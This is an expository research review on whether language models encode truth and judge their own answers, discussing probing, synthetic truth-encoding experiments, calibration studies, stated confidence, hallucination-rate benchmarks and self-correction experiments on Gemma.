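Beckmann and Queloz explain that a model learns to tell two things apart only if doing so helps it predict text. For example, it distinguishes the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because different words tend to follow mentions of each. Similarly, it should learn to separate true sentences from false ones only if different kinds of text tend to follow them.

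Yet models do seem to separate true statements from false ones, in a way that works across different facts. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work with probes found a single boundary in the space of hidden states that can put "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. Researchers have proposed two explanations of what a model gains from this, and in both, the truth of one statement helps predict what the text will state next.

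Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, note that many different authors wrote the training text. A public health agency and a conspiracy website disagree about vaccines, and probably about much else. A model can better predict what an author will claim if it identifies which kind of author wrote the text. Joshi and colleagues call a group of similar authors a persona, and suggest that models separate truth from falsehood by representing whether a text comes from a truthful persona.

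If so, we should be able to predict whether a model will answer truthfully before it answers. Joshi and colleagues tried this with Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions. Probes that read the hidden states at the end of the question predicted whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy. This is modestly better than always guessing "untruthful", which would be right about 61% of the time, since Alpaca answered only about 39% of a sample of these questions truthfully.

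Further training had a larger effect. After fine-tuning on truthful answers to some of the questions, Alpaca answered 74% of the others truthfully, although the two sets had no facts in common. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions didn't help, so the improvement wasn't just from practice at answering. The training seems to have changed which kind of author Alpaca imitates. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, as Joshi and colleagues note, so Alpaca may have improved partly by learning to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false fine-tuning lowered it to 31%.

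They then trained small models on artificial arithmetic to see whether the mix of authors matters. Each equation began with a token for its author and used an operator with two possible meanings. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 would give 5 if it meant addition and 1 if it meant subtraction. The researchers chose one meaning of each operator at random and called it the true one. In some datasets, certain authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the rest, each author used the true meanings of some operators and the false meanings of others. The models reliably extended an author's habits to an operator they had never seen that author use, but only when the authors were consistent.

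Just before a model answered, probes could recover both the true and the false answer from its hidden state, far better than they could recover the answer to an unrelated operation. This suggests that the model computed both answers and output one depending on the author.

The author explanation doesn't settle whether models check claims. If truthful authors have a recognizable style, a model can sort texts by wording alone, as the next-token account would predict. The probes on TruthfulQA fit this reading, because they use the hidden state at the end of the question, before there is an answer to compare with a stored fact. The arithmetic models didn't need to check anything either, since they could identify the author from the first token.

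The arithmetic data also didn't determine which answers were true. In one experiment, two authors mostly used the true meanings and two mostly used the false ones, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the data looking the same. The models learned which group an author belonged to, but the researchers specified which group was right.

### True statements near other true statements

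Ravfogel and colleagues use artificial data with no stylistic clues to reliability, so a model can judge whether a text is reliable only by checking what the text states.

Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example is "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British", where each phrase is one token. Call the tokens x, y, x′ and y′, and write g(x) for the correct attribute of x. With probability ρ the example is true, and both attributes are correct, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′). Otherwise it is false, and both attributes are random draws from the list of all attributes. A hidden variable T records whether the example is true. T never appears in the text, but it applies to both statements, so the first statement contains information about the second.

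Suppose 80% of the examples are true and there are 1,000 possible attributes. A model that has memorized all the correct attributes but ignores whether the first statement was true minimizes its average loss on the second attribute by giving the correct one a probability of about 0.8 and each of the others 0.0002, because these probabilities match how often each attribute occurs. (This is also why a base model's confidence tends to be calibrated.) A model that uses T can do better by giving the correct attribute a probability of 1 in a true example and every attribute 0.001 in a false one. The table shows the loss on the second attribute in bits.

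| Example | Share | Loss ignoring T | Loss knowing T | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 80% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| False | 20% | 12.29 | 9.97 | 2.32 |
| Average | | 2.71 | 1.99 | 0.72 |

As the number of possible attributes grows, the average saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the average information in one toss of the coin. The left-hand term comes from the true examples, where knowing T saves −log₂ ρ bits, and the right-hand term comes from the false ones, where it saves −log₂ (1 − ρ) bits. The average saving is largest, at 1 bit, when half the examples are true. It falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are true, and to zero when all are.

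The model isn't given T, but it can nearly always infer it. A random attribute is correct only once in 1,000 draws, so an example that starts with "the capital of France, Paris" is almost certainly true, while one that starts with "the capital of France, Rome" must be false. To get the saving, the model has to compare the attribute in the text with the one it has stored. In this artificial world, predicting the next token well therefore includes the comparison that the evaluative-access view describes.

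### How a match cancels out

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a very simple model makes the comparison. The model has a single layer, and its attention averages over all the tokens so far. Training produces a pattern in which subjects and attributes have opposite effects on the hidden state. "France" adds to the score for predicting "Paris" and subtracts from an entry that stands for France as a subject. "Paris" adds to the entry for the subject it belongs to, which is France, and subtracts from the score for predicting "Paris". If each of these contributions has size 1, they add up like this:

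| Entry in the hidden state | France, Paris | France, Rome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject: France | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Subject: Italy | 0 | +1 |
| Predict "Paris" | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| Predict "Rome" | 0 | −1 |
| Squared length | 0 | 4 |

The subject's and attribute's contributions cancel completely if the statement is true and not at all if it is false. More generally, let the subject's contributions to the subject entry and the prediction have sizes α₁ and β₁, and let the attribute's have sizes α₂ and β₂. The squared length is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a true statement than for a false one.

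A linear probe can't detect this difference directly, because false statements differ from true ones in many different directions. But language models normally include a step called layer normalization, which in this model divides the hidden state by its length. The state also has some fixed parts, including an entry that marks the position in the text, with a combined squared length of 2. Averaging over two tokens halves the contributions in the table, which quarters their squared length, so a false statement adds 4 × ¼ = 1 to the squared length of the state and a true one adds nothing. After the division, the position entry is 1/√2, or about 0.71, for a true statement and 1/√3, or about 0.58, for a false one. A linear probe using only this entry could tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe could do so in this model without the normalization.

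The difference in length also affects the next prediction. After a true statement, the model divides by a smaller number, so the scores are larger and the softmax puts more probability on the correct second attribute. After "France, Rome", the scores are smaller, and the leftover score for "Paris" ties with the score for the correct answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained all the parts of a network, using 512 subjects and 99% true examples. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorized the attributes and predicted the correct second attribute with almost complete confidence, even after a false statement. A linear probe could separate true from false contexts only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. This separation appeared abruptly, and at around the same time the network started giving the correct attribute less probability after a false statement. This order makes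 sense because a network can't compare a statement with a fact it hasn't stored yet.

The network took longer to learn to separate true statements from false ones when more of the examples were true. It still learned to when 99.9% were true, where doing so could improve prediction by only about 0.01 bits, but not when all of them were. A network that learns what to attend to apparently needs some false statements in its training data, because otherwise attending to the first pair doesn't improve its predictions. The simpler model with fixed attention learned the separation even from true examples alone.

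### Does this happen in real models?

Ravfogel and colleagues also found the two phases when they trained small networks on pairs of English sentences, where both sentences in a pair were true or both were false. But they trained each network on only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so these experiments don't explain how one truth direction could cover capitals, birthplaces and arithmetic.

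They also tested versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its pretraining on ordinary text. For each one, they measured how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could classify the preceding statements as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
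| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the two rise together, without a sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues think this may be because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no sign that normalization creates the truth signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. So the cancellation shows that a network can learn to compare claims with stored facts to predict text, but large models, if they do this at all, probably do it in some other way.

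The behaviour of a larger model, Llama 3 8B, does fit the general idea. The model gave the correct ending of a factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. When the researchers moved its hidden states in the direction of true statements, that probability tended to rise again.

The explanation also requires false statements to cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this in MAVEN-Fact, a set of documents with labels for the events they mention. They kept 71,274 mentions labeled as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Of these, 2.09% were labeled as certain not to have happened. If those were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both have this label with probability 0.0209², or about 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

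The figures show that denials cluster. Ravfogel and colleagues take them as evidence that false assertions cluster, but the labels don't mark false assertions. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-Fact*, had annotators judge from the text alone whether an event happened. "Nobody was injured and no buildings collapsed" would count as two events that certainly didn't happen, even if the sentence is true. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia, which is a poor place to look for clusters of falsehoods. It is still quite plausible that false statements cluster, given how many conspiracy websites there are, but this check doesn't confirm it.

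### Truth or frequency?

Ravfogel and colleagues note that in their model, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject in training. The cancellation works for whatever attribute the model has stored. If 70% of the training pages about a film named the wrong director, the model would store the wrong name, and the correct claim would look false. So the explanation accounts for a signal of agreement with what the model has learned, but gives no reason to expect that signal to stay accurate when an error is common in the training data.

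The artificial data also make errors easy to recognize. Every false attribute is chosen at random, so no particular mistake becomes common. In real text, mistakes often repeat because people copy them from each other or make them for the same reason.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the errors were random. In others, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem, so the wrong solutions were as consistent as the right ones.

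Such a test can overstate a model's preference for the truth if it compares the correct solution with only one error. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten errors. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any single error, though the model has no preference between right and wrong. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all the possible errors together, so that a model without a preference scores 50%.

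When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it on the same data. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the larger models assigned it 49%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Models preferred the false rule's solution in 72% of pairs when that rule made up 60% of the examples, and in 90% of pairs when it made up 80%.

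The result was similar for ordinary prose. Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

In the one exception, a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and models with 86 million parameters assigned 56% of the probability to the correct solution. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiments also did not support the idea in the paper's title, that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress. Krestnikov now treats that idea only as the motivation for the work.

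These problems came with no information about who wrote them or how reliable the surrounding text was. In real text, a rare correction may appear in documents that are accurate about everything else. A model could compare the other statements in those documents with what it has stored and, if most of them match, give the correction more weight than its frequency alone would justify. This would combine the checking in Ravfogel and colleagues' model with the sorting of authors that Joshi and colleagues propose. Researchers could test this by training a model on text in which a false answer is more common overall, but the correct answer appears only in otherwise accurate documents.

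## Are models right as often as their confidence says?

A model may have stored some facts but not others, so it helps to know whether it gives its answers higher probabilities when they are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early and influential study. They mostly used base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

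"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first tests models on multiple-choice questions, measuring a model's confidence by the probabilities it gives to the letters of the options. Without the letters, "Washington" would compete for probability with "George Washington, the first US president", although both are the same answer. The larger models were well calibrated on many sets of questions, including logic problems and TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

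A model only has to find the most plausible option to answer a multiple-choice question. Kadavath and colleagues therefore replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is right only if every other option is wrong. Accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. But the same model was well calibrated again, though overconfident at the extremes, when they showed it one answer at a time and asked whether it was true or false. So the poor results with "none of the above" may have more to do with that option than with judging answers one by one.

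### Asking a model about its own answers

The true-or-false format also works for answers the model wrote itself. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, presented its response in a new prompt as a proposed answer, and asked whether it was true. They call the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). The tasks were trivia questions, arithmetic, school-level word problems, short computer programs, and story passages with a missing word.

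Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated, though the largest model still gave noticeably higher values to right answers than to wrong ones. With twenty examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

A model has difficulty detecting its own mistakes because it only writes answers to which it already assigns a fair probability. Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than their own.

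P(True) improved when the prompt included five answers the model had sampled for the same question. One example asks for the third president of the United States, lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and then asks whether Monroe is correct. Including the samples helped a lot with short answers and less with programs and worked solutions. Kadavath and colleagues compare it to brainstorming. But the list also shows how often the model gives each answer, so the model could do better just by favouring the name that appears twice.

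Kadavath and colleagues point out that P(True) concerns whether an answer is right "according to accepted truth in the wider world", and the model has no explicit way to identify the answer as its own. This makes P(True) a fairly direct test of whether a model can judge a claim. But the word "accepted" matters, because they didn't try to separate what is true from what people say. P(True) might also just reflect how probable the answer's words were, and ruling that out takes a different experiment.

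### Predicting whether it will know

Kadavath and colleagues also had models estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were right as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of two thirds. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole network to predict the target.

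The target isn't always a measure of knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite number between 1 and 100 (a number with divisors other than 1 and itself). The model could be right about three times in four by picking numbers at random.

The trained estimate worked well on new trivia questions and much less well on most other tasks. The table shows the 52-billion-parameter model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, programs and story passages together. Neither version was trained on the word problems.

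| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Story passages | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Arithmetic seems to be an exception, probably because it is an easy case. The problems ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, so the length of the numbers is a good guide to the difficulty. Calibration also transferred badly. The model trained on trivia gave low estimates to nearly everything on the story passages.

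P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had used only questions without added text.

All of this could happen even if P(IK) only measured how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same design but were pretrained on different text. The test set included 650 trivia questions that only A got right and 826 that only B got right.

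| Average P(IK) | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's estimates were about six percentage points higher for the questions it could answer than for those only the other model could answer. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, the two models should have agreed about which set was easier. But A could have learned from its training examples which topics it tends to get right, as could anyone who saw its results.

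In another test, they trained each model to predict the other's results as well as its own. For B's results, training from B reached an AUROC of 0.872, against 0.846 from A. For A's results, the two starting points tied at 0.863. B may be a better starting point in general, which would hide an advantage that A has in predicting itself. Averaging the two comparisons cancels out any such general difference and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for predicting a model's own results. This is a small effect from one pair of similar models, and it doesn't show how well a different kind of observer would do.

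### Confidence in a meaning

The probability of an answer also depends on its wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group has the correct answer.

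The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets each of mathematics problems and factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and it made little difference whether they used a word or a full sentence. Model size didn't matter either, unlike in the multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues.

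Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps to explain why. The base model and the version with only supervised instruction tuning were better calibrated than the version that also had preference tuning, which was clearly miscalibrated. Supervised tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but preference tuning doesn't. So changing the objective seems to harm calibration more than training the model to answer questions instead of continuing text.

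The damage may be partly superficial. Reinforcement learning had made one of Kadavath and colleagues' models look badly miscalibrated, but they largely corrected this on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this lowers a confidence of 99% to 86%. A single adjustment could work this well only if the model's probabilities still carried much of the original information in exaggerated form. The researchers warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such adjustment can fix.

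Written reasoning also made models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, even base models, which became underconfident. For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at every problem, and its mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers, the right answer is almost always the most common one. Its accuracy, judged by its most common answer, is then close to 100%, while its confidence is only 60%.

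Pooling over wordings also improves another measure of confidence. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) take a fact such as where someone died, build one sentence for each possible answer, and compare the sentences' probabilities. With a single wording, the models were overconfident. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 11 percentage points. The gap fell to 3 points when they averaged over five wordings and counted a wording as zero if it led to a different answer.

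Part of this improvement comes simply from counting disagreements as zero, which lowers the confidence, and almost any reduction helps an overconfident model. The pooled method also chooses answers differently, since Kissling and colleagues took the answer with the lowest single-wording confidence when the wordings disagreed. The result still suggests that using only one wording gives a misleading picture of how sure a model is.

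### Why next-token training would produce calibration

Nothing in pretraining mentions confidence in a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the calibration by arguing that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Suppose that on the questions where a model is 70% confident, its favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. Ignore the exact wording and consider two outcomes, that the text gives the model's favourite answer or that it gives some other one. The average loss is

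−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats,

where a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. Other levels of confidence on the same questions would give these losses:

| Confidence in the favourite answer | Average loss (nats) |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 70% | 0.696 |
| 80% | 0.778 |
| 90% | 0.984 |

The loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals its actual accuracy of 60%. Without learning any new facts, the model could lower its confidence to 60% by multiplying the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3. This would lower its loss on the full text of the answers by the same 0.023 nats per question.

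The difficulty is that the model produces one token at a time, so it has to spread this change over the words of the answer. Suppose one of the questions asks for the capital of Australia, and the model is 70% likely to say Canberra and 30% likely to say Sydney. With made-up probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the first word would have to change like this:

| First word | Probability before | Chance that the answer will be Canberra | Probability after |
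| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.35 | 100% | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0% | 0.20 |
| The | 0.50 | 70% | 0.50 |

The probability of "The" doesn't change, because that word doesn't commit the model to an answer. If the model begins with "The capital of Australia is", it has to make the correction at the next word, where the probability of "Canberra" drops from 0.7 to 0.6. This increases the loss on this question, since Canberra is right, but lowers the average loss over all the questions at 70% confidence.

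To make the correction, the model needs information about its likely answer before it writes the first word. The correction depends on how likely the model is to give each answer, not on which answer is correct. If it were 90% likely to say Canberra, a different correction would apply. This seems feasible for a short factual question. But the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before working through it, so training has no easy way to remove the error. This would explain why models lose calibration when they write out their reasoning.

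Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this type would lower its loss, and that the correction requires only a small addition to a model that already has the necessary information about its likely answer. But they assume that pretraining finds the corrections that are easy to learn, and existing proofs support only weaker versions of that assumption.

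Their experiments fit the argument. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the word problem alone. The models were well calibrated in the settings where the add-on could learn to do this, and the add-on mostly failed when the model answered with written reasoning. The experiments covered only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between direct answers and written reasoning. But it is impressive that the test predicts calibration at all, since it never uses the correct answers.

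The argument applies to questions that resemble the pretraining text, so Nakkiran and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA, whose questions involve common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they showed their models the answer options side by side.

### Calibration without checking claims

We would expect next-token training to produce calibrated models, so finding that a model is calibrated doesn't refute the view that it only predicts the next token. A model could be calibrated even if it judged claims by wording alone. Suppose that 20% of the statements in a quiz that contain the word "always" are true, compared with 55% of the rest. A model that looked only for this word and gave probabilities of 20% and 55% would be perfectly calibrated on that quiz. If a model is calibrated, its probabilities fit the cues it uses, but we still don't know what those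 cues are.

A high AUROC is harder to get from crude cues, but it doesn't prove that a model is judging by what it knows either. P(IK) could have reached 0.86 on trivia partly because questions about obscure people look different from questions about famous ones.

Still, the results show that a model can have information about more than its next word. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right about the mechanism, a calibrated base model already has information about what it will probably answer, however it phrases the answer. Evaluative access also requires comparing a claim with stored information. But a model that can anticipate its own answer to "Where was Obama born?" has one of the things it would need to check the claim that he was born in Chicago.

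### When models state their confidence

Most users can't sample 50 answers and group them, so they ask the model how sure it is. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 openly available models on ten tasks. Each model gave an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On the eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers compared this rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

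Across individual questions, the correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. One reason is that the numbers barely varied, and two measures can't correlate well if one is nearly constant. Smaller base models often gave ratings around 8 or 10, and the larger instruction-tuned models often gave their chosen option a probability near 1.

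The models' confidence ratings also differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points in base models and 29 in instruction-tuned ones. Putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised the ratings and weakened their relation to the internal probabilities. Telling the models to report those probabilities didn't significantly help.

A rating of 9 is itself a predicted token, and these results suggest that a high number is often just the usual thing to write there. So the next-token account describes stated confidence rather well. But this doesn't show that the models lack better information, since the internal probabilities can vary while the rating stays at 9. (Those probabilities aren't a perfect standard either, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.)

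The ratings are still somewhat useful. In a small additional study, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano answer each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73% of the time, and weighting the votes by stated confidence raised that to 78%.

### How often current models guess

A model that has information about its own limits could use it to decline questions it can't answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often this happens with a set of 3,000 open questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines the "hallucination rate" as

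wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate excludes questions that the model answers correctly. Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 4%, for two Google models: Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%.

Knowing a lot doesn't stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as Artificial Analysis' description suggests, then the model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

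Rates can also change quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reports 88% for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of the test. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, so learning more facts wouldn't by itself lower it. The improvement more likely comes from training models to decline to answer.

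Developers have had reasons to train models to guess rather than refuse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, guessing can never lower the score. Artificial Analysis (2025) criticized most existing tests for this when it launched its own. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident.

A high hallucination rate doesn't show that a model lacks information about its own limits. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident of its answer to each of 100 questions, and answers them all. It will get about ten wrong, and its hallucination rate will be 100% because it answered all of those instead of declining any.

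A low rate doesn't show that a model has such information. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. A model can get a low rate by declining almost every question. Suppose it could answer half of 100 questions correctly but declines 90 of them at random. It will get about five of the remaining ten wrong, for a rate of about 5%. To find out whether a model declines the questions it would get wrong, testers would have to make it answer the declined questions too and count its errors.

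## Does a model judge its answer separately from the probability of the words?

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1. With greedy decoding, it answers "Sydney". If someone then asks whether that is right, and the model can use only those three probabilities, Sydney is still the most probable answer. To change its answer, the model needs information that didn't affect its first choice.

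Psychologists study the same problem in people. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, use the example of someone deciding whether a pattern is moving left or right. In a first-order model of confidence, a single internal signal x determines both the choice and the confidence in it. The signal varies randomly around 1 if the pattern is moving right and around −1 if it is moving left, and the person answers "right" whenever x is above zero. If both directions are equally common and the signal has a standard deviation of 1, the person's confidence in the choice should be

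1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)).

A signal of 0.5 gives a confidence of 73%. Confidence is never below 50%, because a signal that favoured "left" would have made the person answer "left". Yet people often notice a mistake as soon as they make it. A second-order model explains this with a second signal that is partly independent of the first. If the second signal strongly favours the other answer, the person concludes that their answer was probably wrong.

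In a language model, the first-order signal is the log-probability of the answer. Most questions have more than two possible answers, so even the model's most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3. The model could then reject that answer as probably wrong from this signal alone. But if it is no more likely to reject answers with low log-probabilities than others, its verdicts must depend on something other than how probable the words were.

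### Confidence at the end of the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues investigated where a model's stated confidence comes from. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The hidden state at the line break can depend on the question and the answer, but not on the request, which comes later.

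When the researchers pushed that state in a direction associated with high or low confidence, the rating rose or fell. Pushing the state at the next token had no effect, nor did pushing the state from which the model had predicted the first word of its answer. The researchers also replaced the state at the line break with one from a different question. If the model had been unsure about that other question, its rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. So the state seems to contain a judgement of the answer, not only the answer itself.

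Six measures of log-probability together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. This is good evidence that stated confidence isn't just a report of the log-probability. But the ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability per token. Most of the results also held for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and for the reasoning model Magistral Small.

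### Checking an answer and trying again

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether the same hidden state helps a model reject its wrong answers. Gemma first answered 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding, without written reasoning, and rated its confidence. It then received a new prompt with the question and its answer, and judged whether the answer was correct, yes or no, in a step similar to the P(True) test. Finally, Gemma received its verdict and gave what it now believed was the correct answer.

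The first answers were right 75.5% of the time. Log-probability and stated confidence were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But among the wrong answers, log-probability didn't predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), while stated confidence did (0.737). A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, 0.530 and 0.703, which support the same conclusion. So the probability of the words doesn't explain why Gemma rejects some of its errors and accepts others.

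Stated confidence and the yes-or-no verdict are both reports on the same answer, so their agreement suggests that they share a source. It doesn't show that the source tracks the truth. For that, we have to compare the verdicts on right and wrong answers:

| First answer | Model says yes | Model says no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 98% | 2% |
| Wrong | 68% | 32% |

Gemma clearly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, but it also answers yes most of the time. Signal detection theory separates the ability to distinguish them from the tendency to answer yes. It assumes that the model has an internal score for how right each answer seems, and that it answers yes when the score is above a cutoff. It also assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations.

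We can work out d′ from the two percentages. If 98% of the right answers score above the cutoff, the cutoff must be 2.054 standard deviations below the centre of their curve. By the same reasoning, it is 0.468 standard deviations below the centre for the wrong answers. The distance between the centres is therefore

d′ = 2.054 − 0.468 = 1.59.

The cutoff's position relative to the midpoint between the centres measures the bias:

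c = −(2.054 + 0.468) / 2 = −1.26.

A negative c means that the model is biased towards yes. Kumaran and colleagues report a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, which correspond to a hit rate of 98.5% and a false-alarm rate of 69.3%. The small difference comes from rounding, which matters a lot for percentages this close to 100.

With the same sensitivity and a cutoff at the midpoint, Gemma would catch about 80% of its errors but also reject about 20% of its right answers. Some bias towards yes makes sense when three quarters of the answers are right. The cutoff that gives the most correct verdicts is ln(0.245/0.755)/1.67, or about −0.67. Gemma's cutoff is twice as far from the midpoint, so it accepts many errors that it could reject with the same sensitivity.

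If the assumption about bell curves holds, a d′ of 1.67 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.88. The second look would then be considerably better than either the log-probability or the stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this depends heavily on the assumption. When the verdicts are scored simply as yes or no, their AUROC is only about 0.65.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt, a net gain of about 270 questions. It changed 528 of the 540 wrong answers it had rejected and 328 of the roughly 1,220 wrong answers it had accepted. Only about a third of the changes in each group led to the right answer.

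Kumaran and colleagues argue that random variation can't explain the improvement, because Gemma used greedy decoding both times. But the first answers were usually one to three tokens long, while the second ones often included reasoning or hedging, which could help by itself. The added text also made the second answers harder to grade. GPT-4o, the grader, agreed with a simple text match on 93% of the first answers but only 84% of the second ones. These differences could explain part of the gain of 3.7 percentage points.

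### Wrong answers from someone else

The researchers also had GPT-4o write three wrong answers to each of 1,929 questions. One was plausible, one was on the right topic but clearly wrong, and one was unrelated. The prompt presented them as another candidate's answers. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of the unrelated ones. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers on the same questions.

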